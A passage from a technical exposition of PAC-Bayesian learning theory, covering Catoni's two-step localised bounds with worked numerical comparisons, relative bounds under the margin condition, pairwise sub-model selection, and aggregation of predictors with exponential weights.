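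[1 − τ(1 + β⁻/η)] K(ν, μ̄) ≤ K(ν, ν̂_τ) + τν(S) + τ(2 + (β⁻ + λ)/η) log(3/ε).

In this formula, ν̂_τ(m) is proportional to μ(m) exp(−τI(m)), and S(m) is the integral of the mean empirical risk over two extra stretches of the path, from β⁻ to β and from λ to λ⁺. The user can compute every term on the right-hand side.

### The two-step bound

The last step inserts this inequality into the partially localised bound. Catoni chooses τ = 1/(3 + β⁻/η), "to get something pleasing to read": with this value S(m) enters with coefficient 1 and merges with I(m) into a single integral. Theorem 1.3.15 then states that for β < λ < η/(e^(η/N) − 1), all fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − ε, all posterior weights ν and all posteriors ρ satisfy

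λΦ_{λ/N}(νρ(R)) − βΦ_{−β/N}(νρ(R)) ≤ B₃(ν, ρ),

where B₃(ν, ρ) = ν[ ∫_{β⁻}^{λ⁺} π_exp(−αr)(m, r) dα ] + (3 + β⁻/η) K(ν, ν̂_τ) + ν[K(ρ, π_exp(−λr))] + (4 + (β⁻ + λ)/η) log(4/ε).

The left side is the same as in the partially localised bound, so the same quadratic formula converts B₃ into a bound on the risk. The divergence is now measured from ν̂_τ instead of μ, and it is zero if the user draws the sub-model from ν̂_τ. The weights ν̂_τ have the same form as the best weights in the partially localised bound, but the coefficient in the exponent is about one third instead of one half, so they are more spread out.

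Theorem 1.3.16 is the version for a single pair (m̂, θ̂), drawn once and kept. It adds (3 + β⁻/η) log(1/δ) to the right side, where δ is the probability of failure due to the draw, and replaces each divergence with the corresponding log-density at the drawn pair. For δ = 0.005 and η = 500, the extra term is about 16.6. In return, one event on the sample covers all posteriors at once, so the user may compare several before drawing, which the earlier single-draw theorems do not allow.

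### How much each sub-model adds

Suppose that the user selects the sub-model m̂ with the lowest value of r*(m) + d_e(m) log(λ/β)/(λ − β), the minimum empirical risk penalised for dimension. In the partially localised bound the choice costs 2 log(1/μ(m̂)). Since the prior weights sum to 1, this logarithm can also be written as log Σ μ(m)/μ(m̂). Two-step localisation replaces it with

log Σ [μ(m)/μ(m̂)] exp{ −[I(m) − I(m̂)]/(3 + β⁻/η) }, where I(m) ≈ (λ − β)r*(m) + d_e(m) log(λ/β).

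The selected sub-model contributes 1 to the sum. Every other sub-model contributes its relative prior weight, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as its penalised empirical risk rises.

If η = 500 and, as before, λ = 693, β = 95 and N = 1,000, then β⁻ = 70 and 3 + β⁻/η = 3.14. Each additional error on the sample multiplies a sub-model's contribution by 0.83, and each additional unit of empirical dimension multiplies it by 0.53. With equal prior weights, sub-model A, which makes fifty more errors than B but has five fewer dimensions, contributes 1/578 as much as B. C makes five fewer errors than B but has forty more dimensions, so it contributes less than a ten-billionth as much as B.

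Now suppose the family consists of 1,000 equally weighted sub-models: B, C and 998 with the same figures as A. The sum is 1 + 998/578 = 2.73, and its logarithm is 1.0, compared with log 1,000 = 6.9 without localisation. The localised term is therefore smaller than the unlocalised term would be for three equally weighted sub-models.

Poor sub-models still affect the bound if there are enough of them. With a million copies of A, the logarithm is 7.5 instead of 13.8, and each further tenfold increase in the number of copies adds 2.3 to both. In the 2006 version of the monograph, Catoni wrote that the poor models have little effect on the bound "as long as there are not too many of them". In the 2007 version, he omitted this condition and wrote only that their influence decreases exponentially with their penalised risk.

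### The whole bound for a thousand sub-models

The smaller logarithm does not make the bound smaller. The table shows what each part of the right side contributes when the user selects B from the list of 1,000, at the same λ, β and η and with ε = 0.01.

| Part of the right side | Partially localised | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum empirical risk | 119.6 | 445.1 |
| Empirical dimension of B | 19.8 | 34.9 |
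| Choice of B from the list | 13.8 | 3.1 |
| Confidence | 9.2 | 33.1 |
| Total | 162.4 | 516.3 |
| Bound on the risk | 0.359 | 0.906 |

Localising the weights reduces the part of the bound due to choosing B by 10.7 but increases the rest by 364.6. Most of the increase comes from λ⁺, the upper end of the path, which is 2,296 although λ is 693. The function G_η grows without limit as λ approaches η/(e^(η/N) − 1), which is 771 here, so a value of λ that suits the partially localised bound is far too large for the two-step bound.

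Smaller parameters improve the two-step bound to 0.576, near λ = 470, β = 25 and η = 160, compared with 0.356 for the partially localised bound at its own best values. But the copies of A are harder to distinguish from B at the smaller λ. The logarithm rises to about 4.5, and multiplying it by 3.15 gives a penalty of 14.2 for choosing B, compared with 13.8 without localisation.

Catoni notes that Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, would replace log(4/ε) with log(1/ε), though the derivation would be laborious. This lowers the best two-step bound only to about 0.55.

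### Larger samples and longer lists

A larger sample makes the poor sub-models easier to recognise, but for a list of this length it cannot reverse the order of the two bounds. For any λ and β, the integral in B₃ covers the whole path from β to λ and more, and the confidence term is at least 4 log(4/ε). With M equally weighted sub-models, the partially localised bound adds 2 log M + 2 log(1/ε) to the integral. The two-step bound can therefore be the smaller one only if

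2 log M > 4 log(4/ε) − 2 log(1/ε), that is, M > 16/ε.

At 99 per cent confidence this means more than 1,600 sub-models. The next table gives the bounds for B in the list of 1,000, each at its best parameters, assuming that the minimum empirical risks and dimensions stay the same as N grows.

| Sample size N | Fixed prior | Partially localised | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.576 |
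| 10,000 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.291 |
| 100,000 | 0.217 | 0.214 | 0.227 |

Even with 100,000 examples, the two-step bound is worse than the bound with no localisation, and its excess over 0.20 is about twice that of the partially localised bound.

The two-step bound can be smaller than the partially localised bound only if there are more than 1,600 sub-models, and the actual threshold is far higher. Suppose a list consists of B and copies of A, and there are a million examples. The sum in the logarithm is then practically 1 for any realistic list length, so the two-step bound for B stays at 0.208 while the partially localised bound rises slowly with log M. The two bounds are equal when log M is about 78, or M ≈ 10³⁴. A user would have about that many sub-models after giving equal weight to every subset of 113 measurements.

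These lists also favour the theorem, because every copy of A keeps an empirical risk of 0.25. In a long list of unrelated poor predictors, a few do well on the sample by luck. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026) uses the rate at which this happens. If k independent predictors all have risk p, the lowest empirical risk q among them settles near the value at which

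q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = (log k)/N.

For p = 0.25 and q = 0.20 the left side is 0.0070. At this rate, about 1,100 predictors are enough for the luckiest to match B on 1,000 examples, though the rate ignores slower-growing factors that bring the real number closer to ten thousand. On 10,000 examples, the same rate gives about 10³⁰ predictors. The paper lets the number of bad predictors grow exponentially with the sample size, and the risk of a posterior chosen by a PAC-Bayesian criterion then tends to the risk of the bad predictors. Because exponentially many bad predictors can mislead selection in this way, no valid bound can ignore them altogether.

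### Weaker localisation of the weights

Part of the cost of Theorem 1.3.15 comes from the choice of τ that made it readable. Theorem 1.3.14 allows any smaller τ. Put a = 2τ/[1 − τ(1 + β⁻/η)], so that a = 1 is Catoni's choice. Repeating the last step of the proof for a general a, with Hölder's inequality for the confidence term, gives the right side

ν(I) + aν(S) + [2 + a(1 + β⁻/η)] K(ν, ν̂_τ) + ν[K(ρ, π_exp(−λr))] + [2 + a(2 + (β⁻ + λ)/η)] log(1/ε).

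At a = 0 the weights ν̂_τ equal μ, and the formula reduces to the partially localised bound. A small positive a adds only a small part of the extra path and of the extra confidence term. It also weakens the exponential factor that suppresses poor sub-models, but a large sample makes up for this, because the differences between the scores grow with λ.

With 100,000 examples, λ = 7,000, β = 700, η = 4,500 and a = 0.05, the bound for B in the list of 1,000 sub-models is 0.2127. The partially localised bound is 0.2138 and would be 0.2116 if B were the only sub-model, so weakly localising the weights removes about half of the penalty for the list. If the list has 999,998 copies of A instead of 998, the bound is 0.2135 with a = 0.1 and 0.2161 without localising the weights. With 10,000 examples, however, no positive a improves on the partially localised bound for the list of 1,000.

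For samples of a few thousand examples or fewer, the partially localised or fixed-prior bound is therefore a better choice than two-step localisation of the risk itself. Two-step localisation becomes useful when the sample is large, the list is long and most candidates are clearly worse than the best, but only if it is weaker than the localisation in Theorem 1.3.15.

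## Comparing risks between posteriors and between models

Every bound so far limits a single risk. Relative bounds limit the difference between two risks, and they can be much more precise because the errors that two predictors share cancel. Jean-Yves Audibert began the study of relative PAC-Bayesian bounds in his 2004 doctoral thesis, *PAC-Bayesian Statistical Learning Theory*, and Catoni developed them into methods for choosing both the inverse temperature and the sub-model.

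### Errors that cancel

The empirical risk of a fixed predictor with risk R has a standard deviation of √(R(1 − R)/N) across samples, which is close to √(R/N) when R is small. At R = 0.20 and N = 1,000 it is 0.0126, so samples from a problem where the predictor's risk is 0.20 look much like samples from one where it is 0.21, and no valid bound can reliably separate the two. Localisation reduces the part of the bound that comes from searching through a class, but it cannot remove this uncertainty.

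To compare a predictor θ of risk 0.21 with a predictor θ̃ of risk 0.20, we assign each example a number ψ, which is +1 if only θ errs, −1 if only θ̃ errs, and 0 otherwise. The average of ψ over the N examples in the sample is r′ = r(θ) − r(θ̃). This average has mean R′ = R(θ) − R(θ̃) and variance (M′ − R′²)/N, where M′ is the probability that exactly one of the two predictors errs.

Suppose θ errs alone on 1.5 per cent of new examples and θ̃ alone on 0.5 per cent. Then M′ = 0.02, and the standard deviation of r′ at N = 1,000 is 0.0045. If the two predictors erred independently, M′ would be 0.326 and the standard deviation 0.018. The true difference in risk, 0.01, is more than two standard deviations in the first case and about half of one in the second. These calculations don't give either predictor's risk, so a user who has to report an error rate still needs a direct bound.

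### The exponential moment of a difference

The proof for a single predictor used the mean of exp(−λr), which depends on R alone because each example gives zero or one. The variable ψ takes three values, so its distribution has two free parameters, R′ and M′. Catoni obtains

E[exp(−λr′)] ≤ exp{−λΨ_{λ/N}(R′, M′)}, where Ψ_a(p, m) = −(1/a) log{1 − sinh(a)[p − m tanh(a/2)]}.

For small a, Ψ_a(p, m) is close to p − am/2. Bounding the difference therefore adds a term of about λM′/(2N), compared with about λR(1 − R)/(2N) for a single risk. As before, we then average over a prior, apply the duality lemma, and localise.

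M′ is unknown, but a variant of the inequality replaces it with m′, the fraction of the sample on which exactly one of the two predictors errs. Instead of exp(−λψ/N), take the factor 1 − tψ with t = tanh(γ/N), where γ is a positive number that plays the part of λ. The mean of a product of N such factors is the product of their means. Because ψ is −1, 0 or 1, log(1 − tψ) is a combination of ψ and ψ², and the product therefore depends on the sample only through r′ and m′:

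E[exp{−N log[1 − tanh(γ/N)R′] − γr′ − N log cosh(γ/N) · m′}] ≤ 1.

### The margin condition and fast rates

Let θ̃ now be a predictor that attains the lowest risk in the class, R*. Catoni bounds the excess risk of a posterior ρ, averaged over samples, for any x ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < λ − xλ²/(2N), by

E[ρ(R)] − R* ≤ { ∫_β^λ [π_exp(−αR)(R) − R*] dα + E[K(ρ, π_exp(−λr))] + φ(x)λ²/(2N) } / { λ − xλ²/(2N) − β },

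where φ(x) is the largest value of M′(θ, θ̃) − x[R(θ) − R*] over the class. The integral is the familiar path between two inverse temperatures, and the divergence vanishes for the Gibbs posterior. The function φ is new. It is small if predictors that often err on different examples from θ̃ also have clearly higher risk.

The bound needs no assumption about φ, but the rate at which it shrinks depends on one. The margin condition, due to Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov, requires constants c > 0 and κ ≥ 1 such that every predictor satisfies

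R(θ) − R* ≥ c · D(θ, θ̃)^κ,

where D is the probability that the two predictors give different labels. M′ never exceeds D, and with two labels they are equal. If κ = 1, then M′ ≤ [R(θ) − R*]/c, so φ(1/c) = 0 and the last term in the numerator disappears. As predictors approach the best one in risk, their disagreement with it shrinks in proportion.

With two labels, if the likelier one has probability at least 0.8 for every pattern and θ̃ always predicts it, then disagreeing with θ̃ on a pattern raises the probability of error there by at least 0.6, so the condition holds with κ = 1 and c = 0.6. When c = 1, the best predictor is right wherever any other predictor disagrees with it. Values of κ above 1 allow for patterns whose two labels are almost equally likely, where predicting the less likely one adds little to the risk.

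Under the margin condition, and if d, the counterpart of the empirical dimension for the true risk, is finite, Catoni's Corollary 1.4.7 gives, for a Gibbs posterior with a suitable λ,

E[π_exp(−λr)(R)] − R* ≤ (2 − 1/κ)(κc)^(−1/(2κ−1)) · (8 log(2) d/N)^(κ/(2κ−1)).

At κ = 1 the right side is about 5.55d/(cN) and the prescribed λ is cN/2. The exponent of N falls from 1 at κ = 1 to 2/3 at κ = 2 and approaches 1/2 as κ grows. Under the same assumptions, no estimator can achieve a better worst-case exponent. The next table gives the bound for d = 10.

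| Sample size N | κ = 1, c = 1 | κ = 1, c = 0.6 | κ = 2, c = 1 | Standard deviation of an empirical risk with mean 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.092 | 0.173 | 0.0126 |
| 10,000 | 0.0055 | 0.0092 | 0.037 | 0.0040 |
| 100,000 | 0.00055 | 0.00092 | 0.0080 | 0.0013 |

With 100,000 examples and κ = 1, the bound on the excess risk is smaller than the random error in measuring the risk of a single fixed predictor, so no direct bound could be this precise.

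At N = 1,000 the gain is less certain. For d = 10 and R* = 0.20, the direct localised bound on the average risk was 0.311, an excess of 0.111. The relative bound halves that excess when κ = c = 1, but it is no better at c = 0.5 and much worse at κ = 2. Part of the looseness comes from the simplifications. Without them, the factor at κ = c = 1 is about 3.35 instead of 5.55, with λ = 1.8N and β = 0.3N, which lowers the guarantee from 0.055 to 0.034.

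A larger problem is that the prescribed λ depends on κ, c and d, which the user does not know. For d = 10, N = 1,000 and c = 1, λ is 500 at κ = 1 and 240 at κ = 2. A user who assumes κ = 1 when the true value is 2 gets a guarantee of 0.305 instead of 0.173. Catoni first replaces φ with a version the user can compute from the sample. But this version requires a maximum over the whole class, which Catoni thinks may be unsafe for very complex classes, and the second chapter of the monograph uses a different method.

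### The effective temperature of a posterior

The mean risk π_exp(−βR)(R) of the localised prior decreases continuously as β grows and tends to R* (ignoring sets of predictors with prior weight zero). So for any posterior ρ, a single β gives the localised prior the same risk as ρ. Catoni calls 1/β the effective temperature of ρ. A posterior with a lower effective temperature has a lower risk, so the user can rank posteriors by temperature without knowing ρ(R) or R*.

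To estimate it, let g = ρ(R) − π_exp(−βR)(R). The relative inequality, with the localised prior as the comparison, bounds g in terms of the difference in empirical risk between the two distributions, the average of m′ between them, the divergence K(ρ, π_exp(−βR)), and a confidence term. The first three contain the unknown prior, which the proof removes in three steps.

1. It writes the divergence as βg + K(ρ, π) − K(π_exp(−βR), π) and moves βg to the left side.
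2. It uses the duality lemma to replace most of the remaining terms by their largest possible value, which involves only a Gibbs posterior that the user can compute.
3. It bounds the one quantity left, the mean empirical risk of the localised prior, by applying the same inequality to a second Gibbs posterior.

The result is Theorem 2.1.3. With probability at least 1 − ε, for all posteriors and all β and γ on a grid,

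[N tanh(γ/N) − β] · g ≤ H(ρ, β, γ),

where the user can compute H. For the Gibbs posterior ρ = π_exp(−λ₁r), a slightly simplified form is

H = (γ − λ₁)[π_exp(−λ₁r)(r) − π_exp(−λ₂r)(r)] + V(λ₁) + L + w[V(λ₂) + L].

λ₂ is the inverse temperature of the second Gibbs posterior. V(λ) is a variance term built from m′, L is log(1/ε) plus a term for the grid, and w = (γ − λ₁)(β/λ₂)/[N tanh(γ/N) − βγ/λ₂]. Only the first term can be negative, and it is if ρ makes clearly fewer errors on the sample than the hotter distribution at λ₂.

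If H ≤ 0 and N tanh(γ/N) > β, then g ≤ 0, so the risk of ρ is at most that of the localised prior at β. Let β̂(ρ) be the largest β for which some γ makes H ≤ 0. By Proposition 2.1.5, ρ(R) ≤ π_exp(−β̂R)(R), or equivalently, the effective temperature of ρ is at most 1/β̂.

In a favourable case, N = 100,000, κ = c = 1 and the mean excess is 10/ξ at every inverse temperature ξ, for both the true and the empirical risk. With γ = 16,384, λ₁ = 8,192, β = 1,024, λ₂ = 2,048 and a grid of powers of two, the difference in empirical risk contributes −30.0, the variance at λ₁ adds 3.4, the confidence term adds 10.3 and the last term adds 13.9. The total is −2.4, so the posterior's risk is at most that of the localised prior at β = 1,024, an excess of at most 0.0098. The direct localised bound for sub-model B at this sample size exceeds 0.20 by 0.0116. With 1,000 examples, a similar calculation reaches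 only β = 8, where 10/β is more than 1 and the comparison is uninformative.

The method becomes an estimator when the user computes H for the posteriors π_exp(−γr/2) over the grid, finds the largest admissible β for each γ, and keeps the γ̂ for which this β is largest. Corollaries 2.1.16 and 2.1.17 show that this choice adapts to the problem. When κ = 1, for all sufficiently large N, with probability at least 1 − ε,

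π_exp(−γ̂r/2)(R) ≤ R* + (a₁d/(cN)) · [1 + (a₂/d) log(log(N)/ε)]²,

where a₁ and a₂ are universal constants. For κ > 1 the excess is of order (d/N)^(κ/(2κ−1)), again up to a power of log log N. The user does not need to know κ, c or d. However, Catoni gives no values for the constants or for the sample size at which the result begins to hold, so the corollaries establish a rate and not a figure to report.

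### Selecting a sub-model by pairwise comparison

The effective temperature is a poor guide to choosing between sub-models, especially nested ones, because a localised prior over their union does not concentrate at the right rate. Catoni therefore compares posteriors with each other, each one localised within its own sub-model. Theorem 2.2.2 provides a computable number Δ(ρ, ρ′) such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, ρ′(R) − ρ(R) ≤ Δ(ρ, ρ′) for all pairs. The bound is negative when ρ′(r) − ρ(r) + S_λ < 0 for some λ on the grid, where

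S_λ ≈ (λ/(2N)) · m′(ρ, ρ′) + [complexity of ρ + complexity of ρ′ + confidence and grid terms]/λ.

The complexity of a posterior is an empirical upper estimate of its divergence from the localised prior of its sub-model. Audibert's thesis had already proposed both this way of estimating the divergence and an algorithm based on relative bounds between posteriors. Catoni's alternative algorithm works as follows:

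1. For every sub-model and every β on a grid, compute the Gibbs posterior. These are the candidates.
2. Compute the complexity of each candidate and sort the list from the least complex, ρ₁, to the most complex.
3. Compute Δ for every ordered pair. Since two steps through an intermediate candidate can give a smaller total than the direct comparison, replace each Δ by the smallest sum along any chain of candidates.
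4. For each candidate ρ_k, find t(k), the first position j in the list at which the chained Δ(ρ_j, ρ_k) is positive. The bound then proves that ρ_k is at least as good as every candidate before position j.
5. Choose the candidate with the largest t(k) and, in case of a tie, the least complex of them.

Let t̂ be the largest value of t(k). Theorem 2.2.4 guarantees, with probability at least 1 − ε, that the chosen posterior's risk is no higher than that of any candidate before position t̂. Its risk may exceed that of any other candidate ρ_j, but only by an amount that depends on the complexities and disagreements of candidates no more complex than ρ_j. A huge sub-model at the end of the list therefore does not weaken the comparison with a small one. The argument holds for any valid confidence interval on differences of risk and any definition of complexity.

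The rule is cautious, as the three sub-models show. Suppose N = 1,000, B's posterior makes 50 fewer errors than A's, and exactly one of the two errs on a tenth of the sample. With ten grid values for each inverse temperature and equal weights on the sub-models, the confidence and grid terms alone come to at least 14.8, and S_λ is at least 0.053 even if both complexities are zero. That exceeds the observed difference of 0.05, so the bound is too loose to prove that B is better. If the comparisons with C are also inconclusive, then t is 2 for A and 1 for B and C, and the algorithm returns A, whereas the direct bounds selected B from the same error counts. If the sample is large enough to prove that B is better than A, but not to separate B from C, t rises to 3 for B and the algorithm returns B.

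Theorem 2.2.11 gives the rate of the selected posterior. Let sub-model i have dimension d_i in the sense defined above, let μ(i) be its prior weight, and put

D_i = d_i + log[(1 + log₂ N)/(εμ(i))] + 5.

Under the margin condition, with probability at least 1 − ε, the risk of the chosen posterior exceeds the lowest risk in sub-model i by at most a constant times the larger of

(D_i/N)^(κ/(2κ−1)) and √( δ_i^(1/κ) · D_i/N ),

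for every i simultaneously, where δ_i is the gap between the lowest risk in sub-model i and the lowest risk overall. If a sub-model contains the best predictor, δ_i = 0, and the selected posterior achieves the best possible rate for that sub-model. If several contain it, the guarantee follows the smallest D_i. The algorithm uses neither κ, c nor the dimensions.

The constants are explicit this time, but they are large. When δ_i = 0 and κ tends to 1, the bound on the excess is at least 1,328D_i/(cN). With d_i = 10, c = 1, three equally weighted sub-models and 99 per cent confidence, this is above 1 until N reaches about 31,000. Catoni notes that a more careful choice of parameters would improve the constants.

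### Two-step localisation of relative bounds

The number of sub-models enters D_i through log(1/μ(i)), and two-step localisation can weaken its influence here as it did for direct bounds. Theorem 2.3.2 extends the effective temperature to a two-level posterior νρ. The comparison is with a prior localised at both levels. Inside each sub-model it is π_exp(−βR), and its weight on sub-model m is proportional to

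μ(m) exp{−[β/(1 + ζ)] · π_exp(−βR)(m, R)},

where ζ is a positive number and π_exp(−βR)(m, R) is the mean risk inside the sub-model. The user computes a bound for each β on a grid, takes the largest β at which it is at most zero, and selects the pair ν, ρ for which this value is highest. The guarantee is that νρ has at most the risk of the doubly localised prior at that β.

To prove the theorem, Catoni adds six relative inequalities so that the unknown divergences cancel. The cost is a confidence term of log(2/ε) multiplied by one plus the sum of five positive constants. For a single selected sub-model and a typical parametric class, the rule amounts to minimising

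r*(m) + d_e(m) · [1/λ₀ + (λ₀ − λ₂)/(γλ₂)],

where λ₀ is the inverse temperature of the posterior and λ₂ < λ₀ comes from the bound. The penalty is thus again linear in the empirical dimension.

Catoni only sketches the argument that the bound shrinks at the expected rate. There is also no proof that the risk of the doubly localised prior always falls as β grows, although Catoni expects it to do so in many practical cases.

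Theorem 2.3.9 applies two-step localisation to the direct comparison of two distributions, ν₁ρ₁ and ν₂ρ₂. It starts from the inequality behind the pairwise algorithm, uses localised priors for the weights and the predictors, and substitutes empirical bounds for the resulting divergences. The bound on ν₁ρ₁(R) − ν₂ρ₂(R) can then replace Δ in a selection procedure like the one above.

### Surrogate losses

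Most learning algorithms do not minimise the number of errors directly. They minimise a surrogate loss, such as the squared or logistic loss, which is smoother and easier to optimise. Later work extends fast rates to such losses through Bernstein's condition, which *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* (2023) states for bounded losses as

E[(loss of θ − loss of θ̃)²] ≤ C · [R(θ) − R*] for every θ,

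where C is a constant and R now denotes the expected loss. When the loss counts errors, the left side is M′, so the margin condition with κ = 1 implies Bernstein's condition with C = 1/c. Wang and Yang point out that Alquier proves an average PAC-Bayesian bound with a rate of 1/N under a condition of this type.

A weaker version of the condition raises the excess risk on the right side to a power b between 0 and 1. In *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021), the excess risk then falls like N^(−1/(2−b)), which matches the rate N^(−κ/(2κ−1)) from the margin condition when b = 1/κ. The condition holds with b = 1 for bounded losses with enough curvature, including the bounded squared and logistic losses. The error count has no such curvature, so whether it satisfies the condition depends on the data. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) gives excess-risk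 bounds for single predictors and for posteriors, and these bounds also cover unbounded convex surrogates.

A fast rate for a surrogate loss does not by itself guarantee a fast rate for errors. Suppose labels are 0 or 1, the class contains the true probability p(x) of label 1, and a learner estimates it by q(x) under the squared loss. The excess squared loss is the mean of (q − p)². The classifier that predicts 1 when q ≥ 1/2 differs from the best one only where |2p − 1| ≤ 2|q − p|, and there it raises the probability of error by |2p − 1|. Its excess error rate is at most twice the square root of the excess squared loss, so a rate of 1/N for the loss guarantees only 1/√N for errors. If the margin condition also holds with κ = 1, in the form |2p − 1| ≥ c for every pattern, then |2p − 1| ≤ (2p − 1)²/c and the excess error rate is at most 4/c times the excess squared loss. For example, an excess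 squared loss of 0.0025 guarantees an excess error rate of at most 0.1 without the condition and at most 0.017 with c = 0.6.

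## Combining a finite list of predictors

With the squared loss, a user can average the predictions of several predictors instead of drawing one at random. Averaging helps even in the simplest family, where each sub-model is a single given predictor with no parameters to fit. The user has a list f_1, …, f_M, for instance M forecasting rules fitted to earlier data, and a sample of N new examples with numerical labels. The problem, called aggregation, is to build a predictor whose risk exceeds that of the best one on the list by as little as possible. The risk R is now the expected squared error on a future example, and r is the mean squared error on the sample.

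### Selecting and averaging

Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2023) recall in *Local Risk Bounds for Statistical Aggregation* that every rule for selecting a single predictor has an excess risk of order √(log M/N) on some list of M predictors and some data distribution, where N is the sample size. When two predictors nearly tie, the sample is not enough to tell which is better, so any rule sometimes picks the wrong one. Averaging the predictors reduces the order to log M/N. For M = 1,000 and N = 10,000, ignoring constants, the two orders are 0.026 and 0.0007.

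The reason is an identity for the squared loss. Let f_ρ be the predictor that averages the predictions of the list with weights ρ. Then

R(f_ρ) = ρ(R) − (the variance of the predictions under ρ, averaged over new patterns).

If two predictors differ by 0.2 on every pattern and each has weight one half, the variance of their predictions is 0.01, and the risk of their average is 0.01 below the mean of their risks. Spreading the weight over several predictors may put some of it on poor ones, but the variance of the predictions offsets part of the resulting increase in mean risk.

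### Exponential weights

The exponential weights estimator is the average f_ρ̂ under the Gibbs posterior ρ̂ = π_exp(−λr), usually with a uniform prior π over the list and λ = N/T for a constant temperature T. The classical guarantee is for a modified version, the progressive mixture, which computes the exponential weights estimator on the first i examples for every i from 0 to N and averages the N + 1 results. If all values lie between −1 and 1, the progressive mixture's excess risk is at most 8 log M/(N + 1) on average over samples.

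Lecué and Mendelson (2013), in *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights for low temperatures*, showed that the unmodified estimator is suboptimal when T is too small, and left open whether a larger constant T would work. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, proved that it does. If labels and predictions lie between 0 and b and T ≥ 4b², then

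E[R(f_ρ̂)] ≤ min R + T log M/(N + 1).

The proof leaves out one example at a time.

1. Take N + 1 examples, let S_j be the total loss of f_j on all of them, and let p_j be proportional to exp(−S_j/T). Removing example i multiplies each weight by exp(loss of f_j on example i, divided by T), up to normalisation. The new weights q favour the predictors that do badly on the missing example.
2. For T ≥ 4b², this shift does limited harm: the squared error of the q-average on example i is at most the p-average of the squared errors.
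3. Summing over i bounds the total left-out error by Σ p_j S_j, which by the duality lemma is at most min S_j + T log M.
4. The examples are exchangeable, so the expected error on a left-out example is the risk of the estimator built on N examples. Dividing by N + 1 gives the result.

The factor T log M cannot be improved by much. Suppose that every label is 0, f_1 always predicts 0, and the other M − 1 predictors predict the same constant a, with a² = T log(M − 1)/N. The wrong predictors then together receive exactly half of the weight, so the average prediction is a/2 and the excess risk is T log(M − 1)/(4N) on every sample. Høgsgaard and colleagues show that the factor 1/4 can be replaced by a factor that tends to 1 as M grows. A temperature that grows with N therefore gives a rate slower than log(M)/N.

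### Global and local complexity

In that example every wrong predictor is almost as good as the best one. When most of the list is clearly worse, log M is too pessimistic. Mourtada and colleagues compare two measures of complexity:

C_glob(λ) = −log π[exp(−λR)]/λ and C_loc(λ) = π_exp(−λR)(R).

The local complexity C_loc(ξ) is the mean risk under Catoni's localised prior. The global complexity C_glob(λ) is the average of C_loc(ξ) over temperatures ξ from 0 to λ. Since C_loc decreases in ξ, C_loc(λ) is never larger than C_glob(λ).

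The global complexity arises naturally in sequential prediction, where a forecaster predicts each label after seeing only the earlier ones. The first forecasts use few examples, and their errors count in the average over the whole sequence. The guarantee for the progressive mixture uses this average, although a user who has all N examples does not need to predict from only a few of them.

The classical bound that Mourtada and colleagues localise is a 2006 result by Leung and Barron. It assumes a fixed design: the N patterns are not random, each label equals an unknown function of the pattern plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the risk refers to fresh labels at the same patterns. Exponential weights with λ = N/(4σ²) then satisfy E[R(f_ρ̂)] ≤ C_glob(N/(4σ²)), which for a uniform prior is at most min R + 4σ² log M/N. The localised theorem takes λ = N/(8σ²) and gives

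E[R(f_ρ̂)] ≤ C_loc(N/(16σ²)).

### Where localisation enters the proof

The proof starts from Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula for the average risk of an estimator under Gaussian noise. For exponential weights it reads

E[R(f_ρ̂)] = E[ρ̂(r) − (1 − 4λσ²/N)V],

where V is the variance of the predictions under ρ̂, averaged over the N patterns. The classical proof sets λ = N/(4σ²), and V drops out. The new proof halves λ and keeps the term −V/2.

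The Gibbs posterior minimises ρ(r) + K(ρ, π)/λ, so for any distribution γ that does not depend on the sample,

ρ̂(r) ≤ γ(r) + [K(γ, π) − K(ρ̂, π)]/λ.

Localisation enters here. Let π̄ = π_exp(−λR/2). Expanding both divergences around π̄ gives

K(γ, π) − K(ρ̂, π) = K(γ, π̄) − K(ρ̂, π̄) + (λ/2)[ρ̂(R) − γ(R)].

The unknown normalising constant of π̄ appears in both expansions and cancels, so this proof does not need the random ratio that Catoni had to control for classification. The term −K(ρ̂, π̄) is never positive and can go. What remains is ρ̂(R)/2, which involves the unknown risk. By the averaging identity it equals R(f_ρ̂)/2 + V/2. The second part cancels the −V/2 that the proof kept, and the first moves to the left side. Averaging over samples, where γ(r) has mean γ(R), leaves

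E[R(f_ρ̂)] ≤ γ(R) + (2/λ)K(γ, π̄).

Choosing γ = π̄ removes the divergence and gives the theorem. Choosing instead the distribution that puts all its weight on the best predictor gives a bound that is easier to read. With a uniform prior and Δ_j for the excess risk of f_j,

E[R(f_ρ̂)] ≤ min R + (16σ²/N) log Σ exp(−NΔ_j/(16σ²)).

Clearly worse predictors add little to this sum, as poor sub-models did under two-step localisation.

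### A thousand predictors, ten of them nearly optimal

Let M = 1,000 and σ² = 1. One predictor is the best, nine have an excess risk of 0.005, and the other 990 have an excess risk of 0.2. The table gives each theorem's bound on the average excess risk of exponential weights, with the λ that the theorem prescribes.

| Sample size N | Global bound | Local bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.166 | 0.194 |
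| 1,000 | 0.0225 | 0.0044 |
| 10,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 |
| 100,000 | 0.00028 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

With 100 examples, the poor predictors still hold most of the weight of the localised prior, and the local bound is larger than the global one because the local theorem evaluates the complexity at a quarter of the global theorem's λ. With 1,000 examples, only the ten good predictors matter, and the local bound is about a fifth of the global one. At 100,000 examples, the localised prior sits almost entirely on the best predictor, while the global bound still falls only as (log M)/N.

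The readable form with the sum loses most of this advantage. At N = 1,000 the logarithm of the sum is 2.03, compared with log 10 = 2.30 and log 1,000 = 6.91. But its factor is 16 instead of 4, so the bound is 0.032, while 4σ² log M/N is 0.028. If K predictors are practically tied and the rest are poor, the readable form is smaller than 4σ² log M/N only when M exceeds K⁴. With ten tied predictors, M must exceed 10,000. The theorem has no such threshold. For example, exact ties add nothing to C_loc, since replacing the best predictor with an equally good one leaves the mean risk unchanged.

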